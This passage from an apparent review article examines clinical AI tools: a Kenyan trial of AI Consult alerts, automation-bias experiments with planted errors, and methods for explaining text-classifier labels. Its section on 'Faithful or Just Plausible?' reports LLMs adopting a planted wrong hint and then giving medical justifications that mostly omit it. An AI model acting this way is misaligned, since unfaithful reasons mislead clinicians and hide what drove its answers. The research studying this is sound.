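The control group may also have been a flawed comparison. Unless the trial kept the earlier study's groups, many of its control clinicians had just used AI Consult for 11 weeks. If they had learned to avoid triggering red alerts, as the earlier results suggest, they would have kept some of the benefit without the tool.

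### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

It may seem suspicious that more patients had treatment failures with alerts, but the adjusted result favours them. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Here is an example with two invented clinics:

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
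| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

At both clinics, patients with alerts do better than those without. But three-quarters of the patients with alerts attend the clinic where treatment fails more often, so the alerts look harmful in the bottom row, an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem and gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

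The real trial was unbalanced in the same way. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with alerts and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 saw a clinician with alerts and 585 saw one without. The earlier study had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but the trial apparently didn't.

Agweyu and colleagues used a model that estimates a separate underlying failure rate for each clinic and each clinical officer. The adjusted effect is a better guide than the raw percentages, but its size is quite uncertain because there were only 196 failures to estimate all those rates from, or about two per clinical officer. They also report that the estimates favoured the alerts at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

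NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, but the raw number of failures was slightly higher with alerts.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918 of them (91.8%), and clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The counts in the paper's flow diagram also show how clinicians responded to good and bad advice:

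| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected bad advice more often than good advice, but they were equally likely to follow either in full. These comparisons rest on only 42 cases of bad advice.

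Clinicians in Kenya took at least some of the recommended action after most red alerts, whereas clinicians in Wisconsin dismissed nearly nine in ten opioid alerts. We can't attribute all of the Kenyan clinicians' actions to the alerts, because GPT-4o checks notes while clinicians are still writing them, and some would have taken the recommended step anyway.

The panel judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. This sounds like a damning verdict on the clinicians, but most of it concerns advice they had partly followed:

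| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

The 180 justified cases in the top row match the 180 in which clinicians fully followed safe advice. The panel seems to have applied a demanding standard, under which clinicians should follow good advice completely and need a good reason for doing anything less. Suppose a red alert recommends adding anaemia to the diagnosis, ordering iron studies and asking about diet. A clinician who does everything except order the iron studies, because the family can't afford them, has followed the advice only partly. If the note doesn't mention the cost, a reviewer could easily call the decision unjustified.

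Advice can also be safe and appropriate but unimportant. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are seldom wrong. She also described a baby with a stuffy nose whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

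The 214 cases in the bottom row are better evidence of a problem. In these cases, clinicians did nothing that the alert recommended, and experienced Kenyan physicians thought they should have. They make up about one red alert in five, so there is much to improve even if clinicians handle most red alerts well.

### A Nigerian study in which the reviewers saw the patients

Most of the evidence for AI Consult comes from physicians reading notes. A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that relying on such readings could make an LLM's advice look more useful than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. An LLM then gave written feedback, without colour coding, and the health workers could revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated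 the same patient, and later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41% in response to the feedback, and in 95% of cases they said it helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement. They judged that 64% of the original plans contained an error, and the feedback reduced this by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The revised plans omitted needed medications slightly less often but included unhelpful tests more often.

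The results for laboratory tests were similar. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The researchers also gave 59 of the cases to academic physicians who had never met the patients.

| Plans with any error, same 59 patients | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
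|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Physicians who had seen the patients | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |

One explanation is that a plan can become more thorough and consistent on paper without suiting the patient any better. If a health worker doesn't ask about a symptom, nothing in the notes will reveal the omission to the LLM or a human reader, but the physician in the room may discover it. However, the academic physicians may sometimes have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academics saw more value in the extra treatment the LLM recommended. The 59 cases also aren't typical, because the researchers chose ones where the treating physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or the two versions as very different.

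The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

These results don't transfer directly to Penda. The Nigerian health workers had less training than physicians and knew that nobody would use their plans to treat the patient, while Penda's clinicians were making real decisions with a tool Penda had spent a year adapting. But the Kenyan trial showed a similar pattern, with much better notes but little measurable change in the decisions or outcomes the researchers checked. Penda could test this fairly cheaply by having a physician examine a few hundred patients straight after their visits, some with alerts and some without, and comparing the physician's findings with what the clinical officer wrote.

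## What physicians do when the model is wrong

The Kenyan panel rated only 42 of 1,000 red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, too few to show how clinicians handle bad advice. Researchers can get more cases by planting errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians did much worse when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong, although all had trained in evaluating it. In a follow-up trial, a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy and a coloured confidence signal improved physicians' scores. In another set of experiments, physicians still believed a false AI label after seeing how 60 patients fared.

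The two trials tested advice about diagnosis, and the third set of experiments tested a label on the patient, so none of them used labels on medical text.

### Planted errors in six written cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, and they could also use conventional references.

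Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors.

The main outcome in *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) was a reasoning score. Participating physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed them, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors.

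| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gaps on the flawed cases were twice as large, or about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. (They would be smaller if physicians who spotted one error began to distrust the good advice too.)

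About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger. Physicians may also have turned to ChatGPT mostly for cases they found difficult, where they were least able to catch a mistake.

The training evidently didn't make physicians immune to errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

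### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the trial doesn't isolate automation bias. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter will probably do worse too. The trial compared bad and good advice, both from ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians checked the bad advice less carefully because it came from a machine.

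This is a fair criticism of the design. The gap between the group given bad advice and the control group also depends on how much good advice helped the control group. Suppose physicians name the right diagnosis in 90% of cases with good advice and 55% with bad advice (these numbers are invented). If they would get 75% right with no advice, bad advice lowers their accuracy by 20 points, and the other 15 points of the gap come from good advice helping the control group. If they would get 85% right with no advice, bad advice lowers their accuracy by 30 points.

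However, the physicians had the whole case in front of them, and the errors were supposed to be ones they could find. Accepting incorrect advice in those conditions is automation bias in the ordinary sense, even if they would also have accepted it from a colleague.

The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching physicians how machines fail should help if they trust machines too much, but it won't achieve much if any suggestion is hard to disregard once they have read it.

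To test whether physicians did worse because they knew the advice came from a machine, the trial would need an arm in which they read the same flawed text attributed to a human, such as a consultant. If they did just as badly, the attribution to a machine would not be the cause. Another arm with no advice would separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already used chest X-rays to compare advice attributed to a human with advice attributed to an AI. They showed eight cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with a short history and diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others from an experienced radiologist.

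Radiologists and other physicians were both far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but this didn't stop them from following it. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that much of the harm in Pakistan had little to do with ChatGPT being a machine. Hospitals still have reason to worry, because a model can offer a suggestion on every case, while a colleague comments on only a few.

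*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes close to providing the missing no-advice arm. Thirteen Spanish family physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in some consultations the physician couldn't see the suggestions.

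When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 39% where they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance. Physicians and models make similar mistakes on difficult cases, even when the physicians can't see the model's suggestion, so an experiment that counts every shared mistake as automation bias will overstate that bias.

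The assistant also helped overall. Physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they used it and 62% without it. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which over 200 health professionals were significantly less accurate when given wrong AI recommendations than when working without AI.

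Researchers can also record each physician's answer before showing the advice, which the Pakistan trial didn't do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they revised their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. These revisions corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

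Those 38 are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The rate is low partly because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. Relative self-reliance (RSR), which leaves those cases out, was about 64% in Chanda and colleagues' study, and lower when a citation seemed to support the model.

### A traffic light for the advice

Some of the researchers behind the Pakistan trial then tested a way to make physicians more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), they gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice given to both groups contained errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw a two-part "nudge".

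The first part, at the top of the panel, was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, included to make clear from the start that the advice could be wrong.

The second part was a percentage and a coloured signal for each case. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial under the same title, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour. The examples below are invented and assume that ChatGPT is 90% accurate on the standard tests.

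| Colour | Average confidence | Example ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | 95%, 90% and 70% (average 85%) |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% | 98%, 95% and 92% (average 95%) |
| Green | 100% | 100%, 100% and 100% |

A red alert at Penda meant that GPT-4o had found a serious problem in the clinician's note, but here it means that the models' ratings of ChatGPT's advice are lower than usual. If the ratings are accurate, advice with an average rating of 85% is right 85% of the time, so a physician who rejected all advice marked red would lose a lot of good advice. Green requires complete certainty from all three models, so it should appear less often than Penda's green tick. The usual safety warnings stay on the screen even when the advice is marked green.

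Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the 14-point drop that the planted errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials used different models.

The abstract gives only this average over all six cases, with no separate results for flawed and sound advice. This is an important omission, because a warning that makes physicians reject bad advice may also make them reject good advice. Here are two invented ways to get roughly the same average:

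| Effect of the nudge | On flawed advice | On sound advice | Average when half the advice is flawed | Average when 5% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians become more discerning | +15 points | 0 | +7.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Physicians become more suspicious of everything | +20 points | −5 points | +7.5 points | −3.8 points |

Both would look like a success in the trial, but the second would make physicians perform worse in a hospital where 5% of the advice is flawed. The researchers planned to analyse the effect by colour, which would help tell the two apart.

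It is also debatable whether the nudge reduced automation bias. The coloured signal is a second opinion from three models, so a physician could improve their score by following it as uncritically as others follow ChatGPT. The researchers could test this by including some cases where the signal is misleading, such as orange beside a serious error or red beside sound advice.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect, because the researchers had deliberately changed the advice from what ChatGPT would have written. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models may well make the same mistake and rate the advice highly, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own advice.

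A hospital could show a similar signal beside text labels fairly cheaply by having several models label each report and marking the labels on which they disagree. It would need to measure how often the models all agree on a wrong label.

### Sixty patients with a meaningless label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who use a bad model for long enough notice that patients' outcomes don't match its predictions. It reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, recruited online.

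Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified the patients by how they would respond to a new drug, labelling 30 "highly sensitive" and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and found out immediately whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

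The labels were unrelated to the outcomes. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was the difference, 50, for patients with either label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" |
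|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients. Six or seven more of them would have recovered if they had received it.

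Physicians also gave almost the same ratings in the two experiments, though the drug worked well in one and did nothing in the other, so they seem to have relied mostly on the label. Their rating of 51 in the first experiment looks accurate, but that may be a coincidence, because they gave nearly the same rating when the right answer was 0.

Physicians had trouble noticing that the label was wrong, partly because acting on it changed the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who kept only a rough count of recoveries would have thought the label was right. To discover the error, physicians had to compare only the patients who had received the drug, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

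Even that comparison was fairly weak evidence, because the average physician gave the drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance, so keeping some faith in the label wasn't unreasonable.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them recovered anyway, yet the physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective or better.

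Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable explanation, which is that doctors learn to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. These physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so they probably assumed it had. This could justify following the label when deciding whom to treat, but it is a weaker defence of the final ratings, in which the physicians judged what the drug had done for patients whose outcomes they had just seen.

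The experiments don't show how trust changed from the first patient to the last. The treatment figures are averages over all 60 patients, including the early ones, when the physician had only the label to go on. At the end of the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, so most apparently hadn't concluded that it was wrong. Physicians who considered it more reliable didn't follow it detectably more often, which is another reason not to measure reliance by reported trust.

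As in the Pakistan trial, it is unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with a similar classification, which the instructions apparently didn't present as the work of an AI. A version of the study in which some physicians are told that a panel of specialists wrote the labels would help here too.

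### When the clinician can reread the source

Clinicians can usually check a text label against the original note or report, which gives some protection, but the physicians in Pakistan also had the full written case and still did worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar problem in a study based on written admission records. Less experienced physicians made better diagnoses when they saw an LLM's suggestions, but much of the improvement disappeared when the LLM's answers were biased.

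How much rereading helps probably depends on what the label claims. A clinician can check the label "CT recommended in six months" by finding one sentence in the radiology report, which is much easier than working through a whole case again to check a diagnosis. Labels as easy to check as the CT recommendation would therefore probably lead to smaller losses than those in the Pakistan trial, as long as clinicians open the report.

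The text may not settle whether a label such as "urgent" or "high risk of complications" is correct, so the clinician has to judge. The nearest evidence comes from mammograms. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, each shown with a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions came from a simulated AI, which was right on the first 10 images and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

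| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could look at the mammogram themselves, and the output was a single category, as with many text labels. They still made many mistakes by following it. Like the Pakistan trial, the table is limited because it compares bad suggestions with good ones, so part of the gap could come from the good ones helping.

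Predictions are even harder to check. A clinician who sees "high risk for opioid misuse" can look for the note about a heroin overdose, but no sentence in the record will show whether the patient will relapse. The clinician has to wait for the outcome, as in the drug experiments, and the outcome depends partly on how they responded to the label.

The same thing could happen with an inbox. If nurses question patients more thoroughly when a message is labelled "urgent", they will find more serious problems among those patients, and the label will look more accurate than it is. Clinicians also get much poorer feedback in real clinics than participants did in the drug experiments, because they may not learn what happened to a patient for months, if at all.

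The error rates in these experiments don't apply to other tools. Some of the physicians received advice that was wrong half the time, and the drug labels gave them no information. If the clinicians' own ratings are right, physicians who used the flags for incidental findings in the five emergency departments would have seen very few mistakes. They would have had little practice in spotting one, and might be more likely to miss it than the physicians in Pakistan were. With the radiology proofreaders, the greater danger is that radiologists dismiss correct flags.

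None of these experiments tested errors of omission, where the model shows no label and the clinician has no particular sentence to check.

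## Explaining a label: highlighted words, similar patients and written reasons

An explanation might help if physicians follow wrong advice because they can't tell it from good advice. For example, a nurse who sees that a message was labeled "urgent" because of the word "chest" in "chest freezer" can ignore the label. But many explanations don't show what a label depended on. In a 2026 experiment with skin images, physicians did best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation.

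In a 2025 survey, researchers asked 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, about four ways of explaining a model that reads clinical text and predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Two highlight words, one shows similar patients, and one gives a reason written by an LLM. The researchers chose this task because it resembles the decisions clinicians make when diagnosing disease. They relied on questionnaires, which are a good way to learn what clinicians find clear and what they would change, but can't show whether an explanation helps anyone catch a wrong prediction.

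### Four explanations of one sentence

Suppose a note reads "78-year-old man, drowsy, lactate 6.1, no fever, wife at bedside", and the model puts his risk of dying at 62%. (The note and the numbers are invented. A high lactate in the blood often means that the tissues aren't getting enough oxygen.)

**LIME** works without looking inside the model. The software makes hundreds of copies of the note with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that gives every word a weight, based on how the risk changes when that word is missing. Removing one phrase at a time gives the idea:

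| Version of the note | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Complete | 62% |
| Without "drowsy" | 55% |
| Without "lactate 6.1" | 41% |
| Without "wife at bedside" | 44% |
| Without "no" (so the note reads "fever") | 64% |

The screen would highlight "lactate 6.1" and "wife at bedside". Hospitals call relatives in when a patient is dying, so a model could learn to associate their presence with death. If this man's wife visits every afternoon, the clinician has good reason to think the 62% is too high.

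**Attention-based highlighting** marks the phrases with the largest attention weights inside the model. Most current language models are transformers, which combine information from different words in stages, and attention weights set how much each word contributes at each stage. This method needs only one run of the model, but the weights don't show whether a phrase raised or lowered the predicted risk, so "no fever" could be highlighted as brightly as "lactate 6.1". A word can also have a large weight at one stage and little effect on the final prediction.

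**Retrieval of similar patients** turns the note into a list of numbers and searches old records for the closest matches. The clinician might see an 81-year-old woman with confusion and a lactate of 5.8 who died, and a 75-year-old man with a lactate of 6.4 who recovered. Clinicians can judge whether these are fair comparisons. But two patients are far too few to estimate a risk, and the software may have matched them on something irrelevant, such as a mention of a visiting spouse.

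**A written rationale** comes from an LLM that reads the note. It might write that the patient is elderly and drowsy, and that his raised lactate suggests his tissues are getting too little oxygen. This is the easiest of the four explanations to read, and the only one that explains why lactate matters. But it doesn't mention the wife, so a clinician who relied on it would have no reason to doubt the 62%.

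### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually used, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. The LLM's rationale about the drowsy man is plausible but not faithful. Clinicians can judge only plausibility by reading an explanation, so their high ratings are not evidence that it is faithful.

Researchers often test an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's prediction falls. If the prediction barely changes, the explanation ranked the wrong words highest.

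In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a transformer, on the hospital discharge summaries of 467 patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. In 20 test cases, they used LIME to rank the words by their influence on the prediction, then removed them from the top down. Removing the first one or two words usually made the model's confidence drop sharply, but removing words beyond the third or fourth made little difference. A screen that highlights ten words would therefore include six or seven that hardly matter, and highlighting three would probably be more helpful.

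Many of the top-ranked words also meant little to a reader. The most common included "and", "Your" and stray underscores. When the researchers filtered these out, the remaining words looked far more sensible, such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy". But filtering can make an explanation more plausible and less faithful to how the model works. If the model relied on "Your", which may come from the instructions addressed to the patient, the hospital would want to know. The filter also removed "no", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence in a clinical note.

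LIME also makes the model score a lot of garbled text. Miok and colleagues wrote a note about a woman with chest pain and made 500 copies with words missing. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 75% of a long stay, including one in which the laboratory results had shrunk to "CK-". LIME's weights come from copies like these, so they partly reflect how the model handles broken text. This test probably exaggerates the problem, because the model was trained on kidney stone patients and even the original note was unlike its training data.

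Some of the same researchers had already tried a remedy. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) used one program to extract key phrases from each discharge summary and another to pick out clinical terms, then let LIME remove only those words. In a deletion test on 20 long-stay patients, the area under the curve fell from 0.742 to 0.668. A lower figure means that the prediction dropped faster as the top-ranked words were removed. The improvement is modest, the sample is small, and the paper gives no confidence interval.

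Restricting LIME to medical terms also has a serious drawback. LIME would never remove the words "wife at bedside", so it couldn't reveal that a model relied on them. Changing what the classifier reads may be a better solution, because a model can't rely on words it isn't given. When the researchers gave ModernBERT the key phrases instead of the full summary, with both cut to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), its accuracy rose from 64% to 74%.

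### When one model explains another's label

The TT-XAI study also had an LLM write reasons for a long stay. The prompts contained the discharge summary, with or without the key phrases, but nothing about how the ModernBERT classifier had reached its prediction. The LLM could therefore explain why such a patient might have a long stay, but its reasons would match the factors behind the classifier's prediction only by coincidence.

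Three medical specialists scored the reasons for ten patients from 1 to 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| | Summary only | Summary and key phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.15 |

The key phrases seem to help, but about 85% of the improvement comes from Specialist 2, and Specialist 3 slightly preferred the reasons written without them. (With ten explanations of each kind, the averages couldn't end in .73 or .11. They fit a split of 11 and 9, so one explanation may have been counted in the wrong group.) None of the specialists was asked whether the reasons reflected how the model chose its label, and they had no way to tell.

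An LLM might do better if it could experiment on the classifier. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o do this in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. The classifier, BioLinkBERT, labelled medical research papers as methodologically rigorous or not. Hospitals also use this kind of classifier on patient notes.

For each of 200 papers, GPT-4o masked every token in turn and received the classifier's new probability. It then ran ten more rounds, masking 10 to 30 combinations of tokens it chose in each, and scored every token's importance. Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with those from two established methods, SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP also masks words, and uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for the prediction among them. Integrated gradients uses the network's internal calculations to estimate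 how the prediction changes as the text replaces a blank input.

The test was a version of deletion that treats words for and against the label separately. It measures how far, on average, the label's probability moves in the expected direction as the top-ranked tokens are removed.

| Method | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, given the text | 0.029 |
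| GPT-4o, given only the position of each token | 0.025 |

GPT-4o did very badly. For example, it counted "pilot" as a sign of rigor, while the other two methods and the human appraisal criteria treated it as a sign of a lack of rigor. Letting it read the words made almost no difference.

This is surprising, because GPT-4o had already been given the results of masking each token alone and could have produced a reasonable ranking by copying them out. It also nearly always defined importance sensibly, as the change in the classifier's probability. It probably failed because it couldn't keep track of several hundred numbers, which newer models may do much better. But there is little reason to use an LLM for this step, since SHAP needed only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text, while GPT-4o cost about a dollar per paper.

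Zhou and colleagues also suggest finding the important words with SHAP or integrated gradients and having an LLM put them into a sentence. This is more promising because the LLM would have a faithful starting point, though someone would need to check that it didn't add other reasons.

Even the established methods leave some doubt about which words matter. SHAP and integrated gradients did equally well on the test, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.37. Two hospitals could run the same classifier on the same note and highlight different words if one used SHAP and the other used integrated gradients.

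### When a model explains its own label

A prompted LLM can write a label and a reason together, but the reason may not describe what produced the label. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, with a quotation from the question to support each step. The researchers then blanked out the evidence for one step at a time and asked the question again. Removing the evidence changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

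This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If five findings all point to pneumonia, a good doctor would still diagnose it from four of them.

In another test, which is harder to explain away, the researchers added to each question a hint that a particular wrong option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
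| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

A model tends to agree with an answer its user gives it. The last row is worrying because most of the explanations gave medical grounds for an answer that the model had taken from the hint. Clinical text contains many similar hints. If a referral letter includes the phrase "probably viral", a model might label the case routine because of that phrase but give the patient's mild symptoms as the reason. Newer models may acknowledge hints more often, and a hospital could easily check whether its model does by adding such phrases to old notes.

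*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones.

Asking for a reason can also change the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which asking a model for an explanation made its predictions worse. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, an LLM grades a patient's anaesthetic risk from clinical text. Its developers used a longer prompt to get written reasons, but didn't measure performance with that prompt. A hospital that wanted to show the reasons would need to measure the accuracy of the labels again with the longer prompt.

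An unfaithful reason can still be useful if it points to words the clinician can check, such as "heroin overdose" in a triage note. A link to the sentence containing those words would make checking quicker. Faithfulness matters more for predictions, such as a risk of death. It also matters to whoever maintains the model and needs to know that it responds to mentions of visiting wives.

### Nearly 800 people and an AI for skin images

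The best evidence on whether explanations improve decisions comes from research on images rather than text. In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI to diagnose skin conditions. Laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease.

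Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes four ways the researchers presented the AI's prediction. One showed only the prediction and a confidence level. The others added similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or an explanation written by an LLM. These three closely resemble the methods for text, with the heat map in place of highlighted words.

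In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, LLM explanations had the largest effect on laypeople, raising their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong. Laypeople trusted the explanations in both cases and found vague or generic ones more convincing. The LLM's help also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

If both figures are percentage points relative to working alone, the explanations improve laypeople's accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21/34), and reduce it when the AI is right less often. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by nearly ten points. The AI in the study was accurate enough for laypeople to do better overall.

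Physicians were much harder to mislead than laypeople. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even with a convincing explanation. But they gained less from the LLM's explanations than from any other display, and did best with the bare prediction. Xu suggests that physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

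Laypeople and physicians had different tasks, so training may not account for the whole contrast. But medical students, who knew some medicine but had much less experience, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did, which suggests that training matters. The people who deferred most also did worst without the AI, and it is reasonable for someone who usually misjudges moles to listen to a model that is usually right.

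The physicians' resilience seems to conflict with the trial in Pakistan, where planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The difference may arise because a physician who lists several diagnoses can add the AI's wrong suggestion without dropping the right one. Order may matter too, since physicians deferred more to the AI's answer when they saw it before forming their own, and this effect was particularly strong with LLM explanations. A label is usually already on a patient message when a nurse starts reading, so the steady accuracy of physicians in general may overstate how accurate clinicians remain when a text label is wrong.

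### Preferring an explanation and deciding better with it

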